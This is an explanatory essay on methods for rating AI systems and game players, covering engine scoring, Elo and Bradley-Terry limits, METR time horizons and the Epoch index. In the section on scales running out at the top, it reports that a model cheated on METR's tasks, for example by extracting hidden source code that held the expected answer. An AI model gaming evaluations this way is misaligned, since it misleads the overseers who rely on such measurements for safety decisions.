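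Scoring each move with a chess engine gives dozens of observations per game instead of one result, and it can compare players who never met. In 2023 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman used engine accuracy scores to estimate ratings of 2858 for Magnus Carlsen, 2821 for Garry Kasparov and 2802 for Bobby Fischer, each in his best years.

The opponent still has some influence, because quiet positions offer fewer chances to go wrong. Kaufman left out drawn games because he thought earlier studies had favoured cautious players. As a result, he could not rate Fabiano Caruana, whose world championship match had no decisive classical game. The points on an intrinsic scale also come from the Elo ratings used to calibrate it, so any flaws in those ratings carry over.

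An engine may also misjudge some kinds of position. KataGo misjudged the large rings of stones that Wang and colleagues' adversary led it into, so it would probably have rated some of the moves that lost those games as good. Agreeing with an accurate engine is also not quite the same as playing well. When Neumann and Gros tested their networks on positions with known solutions, the networks' errors poorly predicted how playing strength grew with network size.

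### Opponents of known strength

A more direct method is to let the agent play opponents that already have ratings. Stockfish is convenient for this because it has 21 skill levels. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives approximate ratings of 1,320 for level 0, 1,468 for level 1, 2,204 for level 5 and at least 3,200 for level 20.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes one way to use such an engine. Its language models and several strengths of Stockfish all play in one league, which produces internal ratings. A straight line fitted to the Stockfish results then converts internal ratings into external ones. If two Stockfish settings with external ratings of 2000 and 2600 have internal ratings of 0 and 400, a language model with an internal rating of 200 gets an external rating of 2300. But the internal gap of 400 points predicts that the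 stronger setting will score 91% against the weaker one, while a gap of 600 points would normally predict 97%. When the line's slope is not one, the converted ratings no longer predict results in the usual way.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) used games against Stockfish to rate a version of the language model Llama trained on chess. The model won or drew more than half its games against Stockfish level 7, which the study puts at about 2500, and was rated 2630. General-purpose models did much worse at the time. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated them against Dragon 1, an engine whose levels have estimated chess.com ratings. The average chess.com user is rated 611 and Carlsen is rated 2839. Only o3, on its low reasoning setting, did better than the average user.

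Engines are imperfect reference points. Stockfish's ratings come from games between its own levels, and they change with the version, the hardware and the time allowed per move. The people who maintain computer chess rating lists have had to recalibrate their scales too. A weak level also doesn't play like a weak human. Stockfish looks just as far ahead at level 0 as at level 20, but it is programmed to pick inferior moves more often. An agent that is good at punishing sudden blunders might therefore do better against level 0 than against a person rated 1,320.

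### People as the yardstick

Most games have no calibrated engine, but people can play nearly all of them. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GAMESTORE* that a good test of human-like general intelligence is how well a system learns any game that people might invent and enjoy. One of them, Hernández-Orallo, had earlier warned about developers specialising in fixed tests.

They started from 7,500 popular games on Apple's App Store and Steam and kept 100 that could work as short browser games. A language model wrote the new versions, and human testers played them and asked for corrections. Then 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. A model's score on a game is

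100 × (model's score) / (median human score)

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The overall score is the geometric mean over the 100 games, so a typical person would score about 100. The best of seven models scored 8.5.

The minimum of 1 strongly affects this number. All seven models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games. A model that scores 1 on 35 games and 30 on the other 65 has a geometric mean of 9.1. If the minimum had been 0.1 and the model had scored that on the same 35 games, its mean would have been 4.1. The finding that models were far below people holds with either minimum, but the exact figure depends partly on the scoring rule.

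The human baseline is also rough. Each game's median comes from only about eleven people, all playing that game for the first time. The models could not react in real time, so the game paused every second while they chose their actions. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people.

The score of 8.5 comes from 2025 models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and is probably far out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another test made of unfamiliar games. If models catch up on the existing games, Ying and colleagues can add new ones, since each takes about 30 minutes to produce. They also keep 90% of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

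### Tasks in place of opponents

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many educational tests, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability of i − difficulty of j)))

If the strength si is e^(ability of i) and the strength tj is e^(difficulty of j), this becomes

P(i solves j) = si / (si + tj)

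which is the Bradley-Terry model with a task as the opponent. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. An agent whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty solves it 73% of the time.

The formula still produces a relative scale. As with Elo ratings, only differences matter, and the difficulties are estimated from the results of whichever AI models attempted the tasks. If the Rasch model were exactly right, the choice of AI models wouldn't matter, just as the choice of opponents wouldn't matter for Elo in a pool that fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In practice neither fits perfectly, and a coding task will look easier if most of the AI models tested on it are coding specialists.

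Tasks don't change, so once testers have estimated their difficulties, they can keep those estimates fixed and measure a new model from its own results alone. Freezing a pool of competitors in the same way would turn it into a fixed test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a close relative of item response theory to combine dozens of benchmarks into one index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They treat a whole benchmark as the opponent and predict a model's score on it as

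score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's questions are close to each other in difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so two models can be compared even if they share no test. The fit does not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so they set both by giving the language test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with an α of 1 and a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 should score 50% and GPT-4 about 26%.

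The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the order of the two is uncertain. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

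Epoch refits the index as new data arrive, so a model's value can change even when the model has not. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported values of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, both one to two points below the later figures. Gemini 3 Pro's value was 154.0 in one of Epoch's fits and 153.1 in another. The index is therefore partly relative too, but these changes are smaller than its stated margins of error.

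Benchmarks have a version of the clone problem too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Adding several more coding benchmarks would likewise help the models that are best at coding. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

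Even so, the formula predicts most benchmarks with more than 40 scores fairly accurately, explaining on average 81% of the variation. The choice of index may also matter little for broad conclusions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers evaluate, repeated two of its tests with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and the direction of both results stayed the same.

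### Human working time

An index value of 162 means little by itself. METR, a research non-profit, wanted units that people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model takes.

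METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

Suppose b is 0.5 and the horizon is two hours. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so the model should complete 38% of four-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. In Elo terms, each doubling raises the task's rating by 87 points.

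METR fits every model separately and the human times are fixed in advance, so a new release can't change an older model's horizon. Of the scales discussed here that cover language models' general work, this one depends least on the pool.

The table shows the two scales side by side. The horizons for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported it in October 2026. METR has changed its task set once, so the older figures may not exactly match its current ones.

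| Model | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The scales largely agree about the order of these models. Ho and colleagues even found a formula that converts one into the other:

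horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

### Errors in the human anchor

The human times are less reliable than their units suggest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a time based on successful attempts. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced its current task set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

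Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead of assuming a straight line, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

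Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did. But it uses one shape for all 26 models, which brings back some dependence on the pool, since adding a model could change the horizons of the others.

Human time also leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In video understanding, human time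 was only weakly related to AI success, so it is a poor basis for a scale there.

### Running out at the top

Fixed tasks eventually become too easy. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. A scale measured against perfect play has the same limit, since every agent that plays perfectly gets a rating of 0.

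METR's scale has similar problems. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) then tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust, which matters more because developers use such measurements in safety decisions.

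Defenders of fixed scales can reply that testers only need to add harder tasks and link them to the old ones through models that have taken both. Epoch's index works this way, and it has kept rising even as models neared the maximum score on individual benchmarks. But the links are weakest for the hardest benchmarks, because when only a few models can solve anything on a new benchmark, there is little data for estimating its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates difficulty in these cases.

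Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because someone has to be timed doing them. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their index to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, but the longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours.

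## How far real games depart from a single order of strength

Fixed scales are hard to extend, so it matters how flawed ratings from play are. The standard counterexample is rock-paper-scissors, but few people use it to test skill, so researchers have looked for cycles in chess, Go, StarCraft II and, more recently, games between language models. They found some, and also found that Elo ratings can be wrong even in a pool without cycles.

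### The right order with the wrong gaps

Suppose A beats B in 55% of their games, and B beats C in 52%. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds (1.22 × 1.08 = 1.32) and so predicts that A will beat C in 57% of games. In Elo points, A leads B by 35 and B leads C by 14, so A should lead C by 49. A pool is additive if leads always add up like this.

The rules of a game don't force rating leads to add up from one pair of players to the next. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats C 90% of the time, which is a lead of 382 Elo points. The pool is still transitive, because A beats both of the others and B beats C. B's games might just be close whoever the opponent is.

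If every pair plays equally often, the fit puts A 122 points above B and B 99 points above C. The order is right, but every prediction is wrong by 12 percentage points.

| Result | Actual | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 67% |
| B beats C | 52% | 64% |
| A beats C | 90% | 78% |

Copies of an agent make this worse. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo gives A only about a 63% chance of beating C, because nearly all the games now involve B.

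The order can be wrong too. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, examine pools in which A has the same chance of beating B as of beating C, and B also beats C. When all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks agents by their total wins, so it puts B above A whenever

P(B beats C) > 3 × P(A beats B) − 1

If A wins 55% of its games against each of B and C, B gets a higher Elo rating than A by beating C more than 65% of the time. If A wins at least two thirds of its games against each, B can't overtake it. Elo therefore gets the order wrong in these pools only when the best agent wins narrowly, but many of the comparisons that leaderboards are used to decide are narrow.

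### Splitting the payoff matrix

A method from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics, splits any payoff matrix into an additive part and a cyclic part. It converts each win rate into log-odds, shown here in Elo points, and rates each agent by its average lead over everyone in the pool, including a lead of 0 over itself. In the example, A's rating is (0 + 35 + 382)/3 = 139, B's is −7 and C's is −132. The gaps between these ratings are the additive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

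| Lead | From the results | Additive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 35 | 146 | −111 |
| B over C | 14 | 125 | −111 |
| A over C | 382 | 271 | 111 |

In the cyclic part, B leads A, C leads B and A leads C, each by 111 points, as in rock-paper-scissors. The actual results contain no such cycle. Anything that isn't additive ends up in the cyclic part, so a large cyclic part doesn't prove that a pool contains cycles.

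Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, use this split to measure how far a game departs from Elo's assumptions:

I = (1 + size of cyclic part) / (1 + size of additive part)

The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared log-odds. A value below 1 means the additive part is larger, and the example has a value of 0.69. Hamilton and colleagues tested the measure only on simulated players of rock-paper-scissors. It soon showed whether the additive or the cyclic part was larger, but an accurate value took more than 1,000 games per pair, which is more than most leaderboards play.

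### The disc decomposition

Bertrand and colleagues look for a transitive part that doesn't have to be additive. They give each agent two numbers, u and v, and predict

log-odds of i beating j = ui × vj − vi × uj

Multidimensional Elo adds the same term to an ordinary rating. If u and v are an agent's coordinates on a map, agents that surround the centre form a cycle, and agents that all lie to one side of it have a consistent order. Bertrand and colleagues prove that every such "disc game" is one of these two kinds, apart from borderline cases. Any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, and at most one of them is transitive.

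For a transitive disc game, the formula can take a more readable form:

log-odds of i beating j = ci × cj × (si − sj)

Here s is an agent's strength and c is its consistency. A highly consistent agent reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent one has close results against everybody. If all agents are equally consistent, the formula is the same as Elo's. In the example, one solution gives A, B and C strengths of 2.56, 0 and −1.02, with consistencies of 0.78, 0.10 and 0.78. It reproduces all three results, but we should expect that when fitting six numbers to three results.

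A fairer test is to predict results left out of the fit. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in a range of payoff matrices, mostly from games between programs. Averaged over all the games, their method predicted the hidden entries better than Elo and multidimensional Elo, which uses more numbers per agent. The gains were largest for games known to be cyclic. Extra numbers didn't help in Connect Four or small-board Quoridor, a wall-building game, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

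One disc game is not always enough. In an artificial equal mixture of an additive game and a cyclic one, the typical error was 19 percentage points with Elo, 18 with one disc game, and 5 with two.

Bertrand and colleagues also analysed games between people, using 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. Most pairs of players had met rarely or never, so the researchers kept only pairs with many games. For chess players who had met more than 80 times, the disc game found with their method was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

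Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its largest disc game is transitive, so the real games they call transitive may still contain smaller cycles. Their chess evidence also leaves out most players, since in every game one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200.

### The spinning top

Cycles may well be rarer among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the strategies of a typical game form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that skill level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

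Part of the argument is about what people enjoy. Players want practice to improve their results, so better players must usually beat worse ones, but they also want a choice of styles that counter each other. Few styles remain viable near perfect play. There is also little variety among the weakest strategies, because very few strategies lose to all the others.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that long cycles exist. Suppose two players can use their early moves to send each other messages while either can still win. Each player first sends the identity number of its strategy and reads its opponent's. Both then look up in a table which strategy should win, and play to bring about that result. If each player can send n bits, there are 2^n identity numbers, and the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle.

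In tic-tac-toe, players can send 5.58 bits through their moves, enough to allow any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In Go, they can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on separate halves of the board, so there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Sensible players wouldn't play this way, and the proof shows only that the rules allow huge cycles, not that they occur in practice. It also suggests why strong play leaves less room for cycles, since players who have to find good moves can't use those moves to send messages.

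To look for the shape in practice, they used nine games:

- tic-tac-toe and a reversed version in which making a line loses
- Connect Four
- Hex on a 3×3 board
- Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- StarCraft II

For all the games except StarCraft II, the agents were about 1,000 versions of a search program that differed in how far they looked ahead and in the random numbers they used. Some of the agents tried to lose.

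"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measures the width with "Nash clusters". The first cluster contains every strategy that receives any weight in the pool's Nash equilibrium. Removing those strategies and solving the game again gives the second cluster, and so on until none are left. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies are in one cluster. In a transitive pool without ties, each cluster has a single member, because the best remaining strategy always gets all the weight.

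All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. This is reasonable evidence for small board games, but the choice of agents helped produce the shape, since its lower half depends on including agents that try to lose. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

In some other games, the clusters keep growing as skill increases, because a strong player has to choose unpredictably among more and more options. In Blotto, for example, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and any fixed division loses to some other one. Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card form of poker, looks similar. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that game theorists invented such games for study rather than enjoyment. But ordinary poker also rewards unpredictability, so it may not narrow near the top the way Go does.

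### Cycles in human chess

Programs that search a few moves ahead may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the shape in human games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess, whose records go back to 2013.

Most pairs of players never meet, so Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. They computed the average result between every two groups, giving both colours equal weight. They then formed Nash clusters and counted the three-way cycles passing through each group. As *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains, when every pair has a winner, the results fit a single order if and only if there are no three-way cycles.

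Both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both websites. Most players are in that range too. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles could be one reason many people get stuck there, since improving would mean learning to beat many different styles.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. A group of players with similar ratings includes many styles, and averaging over them hides the differences that cause cycles. Neighbouring groups are also so evenly matched that luck can decide which one appears to beat the other. If three groups are equal, their results form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles.

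Missing data may add to the bulge in cycles at middle ratings. When two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions are perfectly transitive, so this removes cycles, presumably most often at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The study's findings are compatible with the transitive order that Bertrand and colleagues found among elite players, but it is hard to tell how much of the bulge comes from actual styles of play.

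### What Elo estimates when its assumptions fail

Ratings can settle around fixed values even when a pool contains cycles. Hamilton and colleagues prove that if each player's chances against each opponent and the frequency of each pairing stay fixed, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero. The schedule must also connect all the players, directly or through others. Game-by-game ratings tend to move towards these values and then fluctuate around them.

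However, these values depend on who plays whom unless the pool is additive. The table below shows the fitted leads for A, B and C, whose chances are the same in every row.

| Pairs that play | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| A–C and B–C | 368 | 14 | 382 |
| A–B and A–C | 35 | 347 | 382 |
| All three, equally often | 122 | 99 | 221 |

More games would not bring the rows closer together, because none of the differences come from luck. The choice of opponents can even reverse the order of two agents' ratings. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 99 to 1. A is rated 7 points above B if they play only each other, but about 790 points below B if both play only C.

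Many websites match players with similar ratings, so who plays whom depends on earlier results. Hamilton and colleagues think this helps explain an earlier finding that ratings may never settle under such matching. The same dependence explains why the ratings of the top models fell when Plomecka and colleagues simulated returning those models to Game Arena with a different mix of opponents.

### AlphaStar's league

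Cycles also cause problems during training for programs that learn by playing themselves. In plain self-play, each new version learns to beat the current one. If the game is transitive, every version is better than all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, a program that has learned Rock moves on to Paper, then Scissors, then back to Rock.

Ratings can hide departures from a single order of strength. Suppose each version of an agent beats the previous one 76% of the time, and only neighbouring versions play each other. Each version is then rated 200 points above the previous one, so the fourth is rated 600 points above the first, even if those two play in exactly the same way.

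DeepMind faced this problem when it built AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. Bertrand and colleagues quote DeepMind's description of self-play as "more forgetful", meaning that new versions could lose to strategies that older ones had known how to beat. DeepMind responded with a league in which agents also trained against past members. It added "exploiters", some of which trained against the main agents and others against the league as a whole. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, because their job was to expose weaknesses that the main agents still had to fix.

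Czarnecki and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this should work. If the training population contains a complete Nash cluster, any new agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. They also simulated training on their payoff matrices, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but populations above a certain size reached the strongest strategy in almost all the real games. No population size was enough in a purely cyclic game, while a single agent was enough in a purely additive one. Sanjaya and colleagues found that a population of 50 was enough with the human chess data.

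According to the disc decomposition, the payoff matrix of the finished 900-agent league is mostly transitive, so a rating list would put most of the agents in a sensible order. But the Nash clusters are largest at middling levels of strength, and a rating list would hide this. It would also give a low rating to an exploiter that beats the best agent and loses to nearly everyone else, even though that exploiter is the best agent's most useful training opponent. An equilibrium can give the exploiter weight for that one win.

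The league's payoff matrix is weaker evidence about StarCraft II itself because, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, the training process produced an unusual sample of strategies. The earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose, because all the later ones trained to beat them. Cycles appeared as DeepMind added exploiters, so the number of cycles depends partly on the number of exploiters.

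### Cycles among language models

The clearest count of cycles among language models comes from Werewolf, where the full set of games contains none. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled the games and found an average of 0.05 cycles per sample. With only 1,000 games, the average was about two, so a small tournament can easily appear to contain cycles that would disappear with more games.

Poker results are harder to interpret. In Game Arena's tournament of ten models, every pair played 20,000 hands in matches of 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost far more than any other model, at 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Grok 4 came third on winnings but won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents.

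The published results could fit a single consistent order, even though they look like a set of cycles. GPT-5.2 and o3 would be at the top, Grok 4 seventh, GPT-5 mini eighth and the two Gemini models last. The surprise comes from comparing matches won with chips won, because Grok 4 wins a lot of chips from a few opponents, much as Tartanian2 did in the 2008 poker competition.

Differences between games are easier to see. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was first in chess and eighth in poker, while GPT-5.2 was first in poker and fourth in chess. Combining games can create cycles even if every game has a consistent order. Suppose the order from strongest to weakest is A, B, C in one game, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two of the three games. Plomecka and colleagues don't report how many cycles they found for their ten games.

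Agents built for a single game can also have ratings that disagree with their head-to-head results. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes agents trained by league self-play for a card game with luck and hidden cards. In 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20 agents, the lower-rated agent clearly beat the higher-rated one. If all the agents were equally good, luck would produce only about five such results.

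One of these agents came second in a 20-agent playoff by Bradley-Terry rating but ninth by matches won. It took an average of 64.6% of the games in the eight matches it won and 46.1% in the eleven it lost. In a separate 50-agent tournament, it came first by rating and eighth by matches won. These reversals show that the pool isn't additive, but they could occur without any cycles.

### When an average rating is good enough

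Departures from additivity matter more when two agents have similar ratings. A departure of 50 points hardly affects a comparison between agents 300 points apart, but it can easily reverse the order of agents 20 points apart. This is another reason to trust Game Arena's combined list more for broad levels of strength than for the order of neighbouring agents, many of which differ by less than 10 points.

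How much these departures matter also depends on what the rating is for. If every pair plays equally often, an agent's average result estimates how often it will beat opponents like those in the pool, even if there are cycles. That may be all a tournament organiser wants to know. But the average predicts individual matches poorly when the payoff matrix differs from what the fitted ratings predict. Organisers can easily check for this by publishing the matrix and listing the pairs in which the lower-rated agent clearly wins.

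An agent's average result is most misleading when someone can choose an opponent to exploit that agent. A pool of models with similar training may contain few cycles only because nobody has entered an agent trained to exploit one of them. KataGo beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat an adversary trained against KataGo, and that adversary beats KataGo. An ordinary rating list of Go programs would not have revealed this cycle.

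## Whether ratings keep their meaning as the pool changes

Even a pool without cycles gains and loses members. Companies release new models and retire old ones, just as children take up chess and adults give it up. A rating of 1500 can then stand for a different level of play than it did five years earlier, even if the formula is the same. Chess federations have struggled with this for decades and have far more data on it than anyone who rates AI agents.

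### How points enter and leave

In Elo's game-by-game method, the winner gains what the loser loses, as long as both have the same K-factor. The players' combined total therefore changes only when someone joins or leaves. Suppose ten equally good players all have ratings of 1500, for a total of 15,000. An eleventh player, just as good, joins with a rating of 1000, which raises the total to 16,000. The newcomer wins more often than the ratings predict and takes points from the others until all eleven are rated about 1455. If the newcomer quits, the other ten stay at about 1455, and a second newcomer of the same kind would bring them down to about 1413. Their ratings have deflated, although nobody plays worse. Newcomers who start too high have the opposite effect.

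Unequal K-factors can also add points to the pool. As ChessBase explains, juniors have had a K of 40 since 2014, while many adults have 20. A junior who beats an equally rated adult gains 20 points and the adult loses 10, so the pool gains 10. If the junior loses, the pool loses 10. The rule therefore adds points on balance only while juniors do better than their ratings predict.

Ratings can also stop being comparable between groups when the groups stop playing each other. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan treats it as proven that World Chess Federation (FIDE) and US federation ratings have drifted relative to each other.

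A joint Bradley-Terry fit calculates every rating afresh from the results, so it doesn't carry over a stock of points that could be lost. It still needs games that link the groups of agents, and adding new agents can change the existing agents' ratings.

### Inflation and deflation in human chess

For a long time, inflation was the more common worry. Around 1979 only one active player, Anatoly Karpov, had a rating above 2700. In July 2017 there were 47, according to Chessdom's *Deflation. The 2700 club is at its lowest number since 2011*. Such an increase could come from inflation or from better play, and studies of the moves themselves can at least roughly separate the two. Regan and Haworth's engine analysis found little or no inflation up to 2009, and ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* reports that, by such methods, a 2700 player today is about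 as good as one in 1971. Most of the increase in players above 2700 therefore seems to reflect better play.

Among lower-rated players, the evidence points to deflation. FIDE lowered its minimum rating from 2205 to 2005 in 1993 and then in steps to 1000, which let in many children and beginners. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* uses an engine to measure the average error per move, in hundredths of a pawn, of players with similar ratings. This error hardly changed between 1993 and 2004 but shrank after the minimum fell to 1600 in 2004, so a given rating now stood for better play. Opening preparation with engines might explain part of this, because memorised moves count as accurate.

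In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report on proposals he made to FIDE as a consultant, Sonas (2024) compares predicted and actual results over five years of games. Players with a 200-point lead were predicted to score 76% but scored 68%, the result expected from a lead of about 130 points. Players rated near 1000 were predicted to score 8% against opponents rated near 1400 but scored 19%. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the published rating differences.

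Sonas attributes the fall in ratings to the formula that sets new players' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players started between 1600 and 1899. Some started too low and took points from the pool, while others started too high and added points to it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. By 2020–2022 the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started there gained the most points in their first games. Their opponents became slightly underrated and took points from others in turn. The world's best players were the last to lose points because they mostly play each other.

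The list had therefore stretched downwards instead of sinking evenly, and Sonas thinks "downward expansion" is a more accurate name than deflation. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. Adding the same number to every rating would not have corrected the stretching. FIDE also began counting two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents in each new player's first rating, which pulls extreme starting values towards the middle. When Sonas simulated the changes on games from 2022 and 2023, they removed about two thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores.

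They may not have stopped the drift. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) finds that up to June 2025 the average rating was still falling by about a point a month, and fixed percentiles of the list were falling too. New players could also explain these declines, since about 3,500 join every month and an influx of weak players lowers both the average and the percentiles even if every rating keeps its meaning. Repeating Sonas's comparison of predicted and actual scores would be a better test of drift.

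Another check is to track the rating of a player that never changes. The forum post *why is there rating deflation on lichess* does this with three of the website's Maia bots, programs built to imitate human players. All three had lost more than 100 points in three years. The poster concludes that ratings on the site had probably deflated by a similar amount. That is plausible, but regular opponents may also have learned how to beat the bots.

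### The Swedish computer list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published a rating list of chess programs from the 1980s until 2023. The programs played mostly against each other, so their ratings could drift from the human scale without any sign in the results. The association checked the list against games with people and kept finding the ratings too high. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points, and another of 100 points in 2000.

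If a program is rated 100 points too high, its rating implies that it will score 64% against an equally strong person. Subtracting 100 points from every program's rating corrects the average but leaves the gaps between programs unchanged. Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum that May, that these gaps were the real problem, because the top programs were rated too high relative to human players and the bottom ones too low. He attributed this to the programs having the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books. A program that is slightly better at all of these will reliably beat its rivals, but it may gain much less against a person who loses for other reasons.

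Later results against people partly support him. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, found that the strongest programs did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them, and that the shortfall grew with the gap. The program Shredder, for example, scored 8.5 out of 10 in both sections of a tournament in Argentina, although its opponents in one section were on average 120 points weaker than in the other. Twenty games are weak evidence on their own. Sonas's later work for FIDE also found that human favourites fall short of their predicted scores, so some of the stretching may have been in the human ratings.

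Estimates of engine strength still differed after the correction of 2000. The Swedish list rated Shredder at 2791 at the end of 2003, while Sonas had put it at 2700 to 2720 that August. In a 2020 forum thread, *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, one member estimated that gaps between engines rated 2600 to 3500 are about 1.5 times as large as they would be on the human scale, but that gaps between 1900 and 2600 are smaller than on the human scale. No human has reached 2900, so hardly any games could test the estimate for the higher range.

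### Ratings among versions of one program

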